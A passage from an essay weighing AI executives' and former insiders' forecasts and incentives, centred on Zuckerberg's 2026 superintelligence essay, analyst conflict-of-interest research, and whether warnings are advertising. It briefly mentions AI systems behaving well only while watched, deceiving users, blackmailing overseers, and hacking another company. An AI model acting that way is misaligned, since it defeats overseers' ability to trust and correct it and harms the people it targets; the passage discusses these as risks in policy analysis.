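Zuckerberg agrees with other executives about timing but little else. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he writes that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He says he is surprised that so many people who develop AI talk about doom, and that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

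He thinks the main danger is that a few people, companies or governments, or AI itself, will control superintelligence, and his remedy is to give it to everyone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could likewise break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people could use them to make every system more secure.

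Zuckerberg's argument works best where defenders can use the same ability as attackers. It is weaker for biological weapons, because one attacker might start a pandemic even if many other people have AI to help them design vaccines. He answers that governments should approve new treatments faster and control dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge. He would change his approach if harmful examples began to emerge, but the first example could be a pandemic.

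He also rejects the usual idea of alignment, arguing that people disagree about values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. He wants each person's AI to pursue that person's goals within legal and safety limits, and expects many such systems to keep one another in check. This assumes that developers can make an AI reliably adopt somebody's goals, a problem that Pachocki and Amodei both treat as unsolved. Zuckerberg replies that billions of people won't use agents they can't trust, so wide adoption would show that developers had solved it. But people could trust an agent that behaved well only while they were watching it, as Agent-4's supervisors did for a time in "AI 2027".

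Zuckerberg sees recursive self-improvement as a problem for his own plan. An AI that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies devote a "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. But an AI with a 100-fold advantage would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match the other 99%, so a majority would be far too small unless everyone else quickly got the same improvement.

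Zuckerberg, a serving executive, agrees with the former insider's group on one point. He says the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, as OpenBrain does in "AI 2027". But Plan A would address that danger by capping capability, while Zuckerberg warns that America could lose its lead if its releases are delayed by even a month.

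Zuckerberg's policy proposals fit Meta's position closely. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the clear leaders and say Meta's earlier Llama models underwhelmed Silicon Valley. Zuckerberg wants to let models learn from one another's output, whereas Amodei wants to restrict unauthorized distillation. A company that is behind has more to gain from this kind of learning and less to lose. Meta's apps also reach billions of people, so a plan to distribute superintelligence to billions gives the company an obvious role.

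Strategic position explains Amodei's proposals less well. A law that froze every company in place would benefit the leaders, but Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's training delay both give trailing companies time to catch up. This is close to the observation that would count against the explanation, although Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait gives competitors little time.

Zuckerberg's essay does no better than Altman's 2025 post on the candor checks. He says AI might put humanity "in peril", but doesn't say how. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that the essay appeared days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg doesn't mention the hack, though he cites Hugging Face as an example of a company that used open models to repair its security. His main concession is to give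 Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them.

### What stock analysts tell different readers

Executives know that investors, recruits and legislators may all read the same essay, so it is hard to tell how much they tailor it to any one group. Economists have studied a similar problem among stock analysts. An investment bank that helps a company sell its shares may also employ analysts who advise the public on whether to buy them. The bank wants to please the company even though investors want honest advice.

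Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared analysts' recommendations of shares in companies that had recently gone public. Shares recommended by analysts at the underwriter, the bank that had sold the shares, did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated brokers before the recommendation, when it came out and afterwards. Investors allowed for some of the bias but not all.

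The analysts may still have been sincere. A bank may win a company's business because its analyst admires the company, which is selection again. To distinguish selection from dishonesty, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) compares analysts' recommendations, such as "buy", with their earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be positive in both, but an analyst who wants to please the company has a reason to recommend its shares while forecasting slightly low earnings, so that managers can beat the forecast.

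Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that, among analysts whose banks had ties to the company, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts. They didn't find this among unaffiliated analysts. In an earlier version of the study, they also showed that small investors follow recommendations but not earnings forecasts, so the flattering message reached the people likely to act on it. But analysts varied a lot, and the same individuals tended to keep distorting, so a conflict of interest alone doesn't reliably predict what any one person will do.

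We can look for the same pattern among AI executives by comparing what they tell different audiences. Altman's October remarks to his staff largely matched his public warnings, which counts against the audience explanation. The contrast between Anthropic's filing and Amodei's November essay supports it, although securities law may explain the contrast. Anthropic has also made huge commitments to buy computing power, which would be reckless if its leaders privately expected AI progress to stall. Their early dates are therefore probably sincere, though they may be wrong.

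The parallel with analysts is limited. Researchers can check thousands of share recommendations against prices within a year or so, but there are only a handful of AGI forecasts, and most can't be checked yet. Former insiders aren't a neutral comparison group, since they have interests of their own. A bank gains from a favorable rating, whereas an AI company might gain or lose from a warning that its product could kill people.

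### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics often say AI executives warn about their products to sell them. A model that could take over the world must be very capable, so customers and investors may hear the warning as a boast. Some critics made this argument about Amodei's pacing essays because Anthropic was selling shares, but it applies to executives' warnings generally.

The argument that executives' warnings are advertising is more convincing for some warnings than for others. A forecast of mass job losses may attract an employer who wants to cut costs, and a bank may want to buy the model best at finding security flaws. But it is hard to see why a customer would want a model that deceives its users or blackmails the people in charge of it. If executives were only advertising, they should emphasize what their models can do and say little about whether anyone can control them, yet Amodei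 and Pachocki both write at length about control.

Zuckerberg also shows that an executive can promote AI without frightening people. He promises personal tutors, agents that work around the clock, help with starting a business, and free versions for billions of people. These promises resemble ordinary advertising much more than Amodei's essays do.

The usual reply to the critics is that warnings invite regulation, which companies would rather avoid. Meta's spending suggests that regulation would indeed hurt them. According to Platformer, the company has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

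But the reply holds only if legislators will act on the warnings. An executive who expects Congress to do nothing can ask for strict rules at little risk and gain a reputation for responsibility. He may also hope for rules that hurt his competitors more than his own company. The companies' actions, such as Anthropic's training delay or OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, are therefore better evidence than the warnings of whether executives are sincere.

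A sincere warning can still help sales, so readers don't have to choose between believing an executive and noticing that he benefits.

### What former insiders stand to gain

Former lab staff no longer have to protect an employer, but they still have interests. A nonprofit that warns about AI needs donors, and people who already worry about AI are the most likely to give. It also needs readers, who are more likely to share a story about extinction than one about slow progress. These incentives would favor early dates and vivid disasters. Someone who has published a famous forecast also has a reputation to defend, and so would be reluctant to change its dates.

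The AI Futures Project only partly fits these predictions. Within nine months of publishing "AI 2027", it moved its dates later, although this made its best-known title look wrong. It has also published a list of the forecasts it got wrong. But in November 2026 it announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all", which suited its readers and its reputation. Revising openly can earn a forecaster trust, so the earlier change may have harmed the group less than it seems.

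Donors who fund work on AI risk don't always get alarming forecasts. Karger and colleagues had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of this work, yet the median respondent in each of their five groups predicted economic growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. But their survey collected other people's forecasts, and a donor has more influence when it can choose whose forecast to fund.

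Aschenbrenner's stake as an investor predicts his forecast of enormous spending on AI, but not his forecast of a government takeover.

Donors, readers and investors reward former insiders for saying that AGI is close, and executives have similar reasons to say so when they raise money or recruit staff. These shared incentives may explain why the two groups agree more about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. Their agreement about dates would be stronger evidence if one group stood to gain from saying that AGI was far away.
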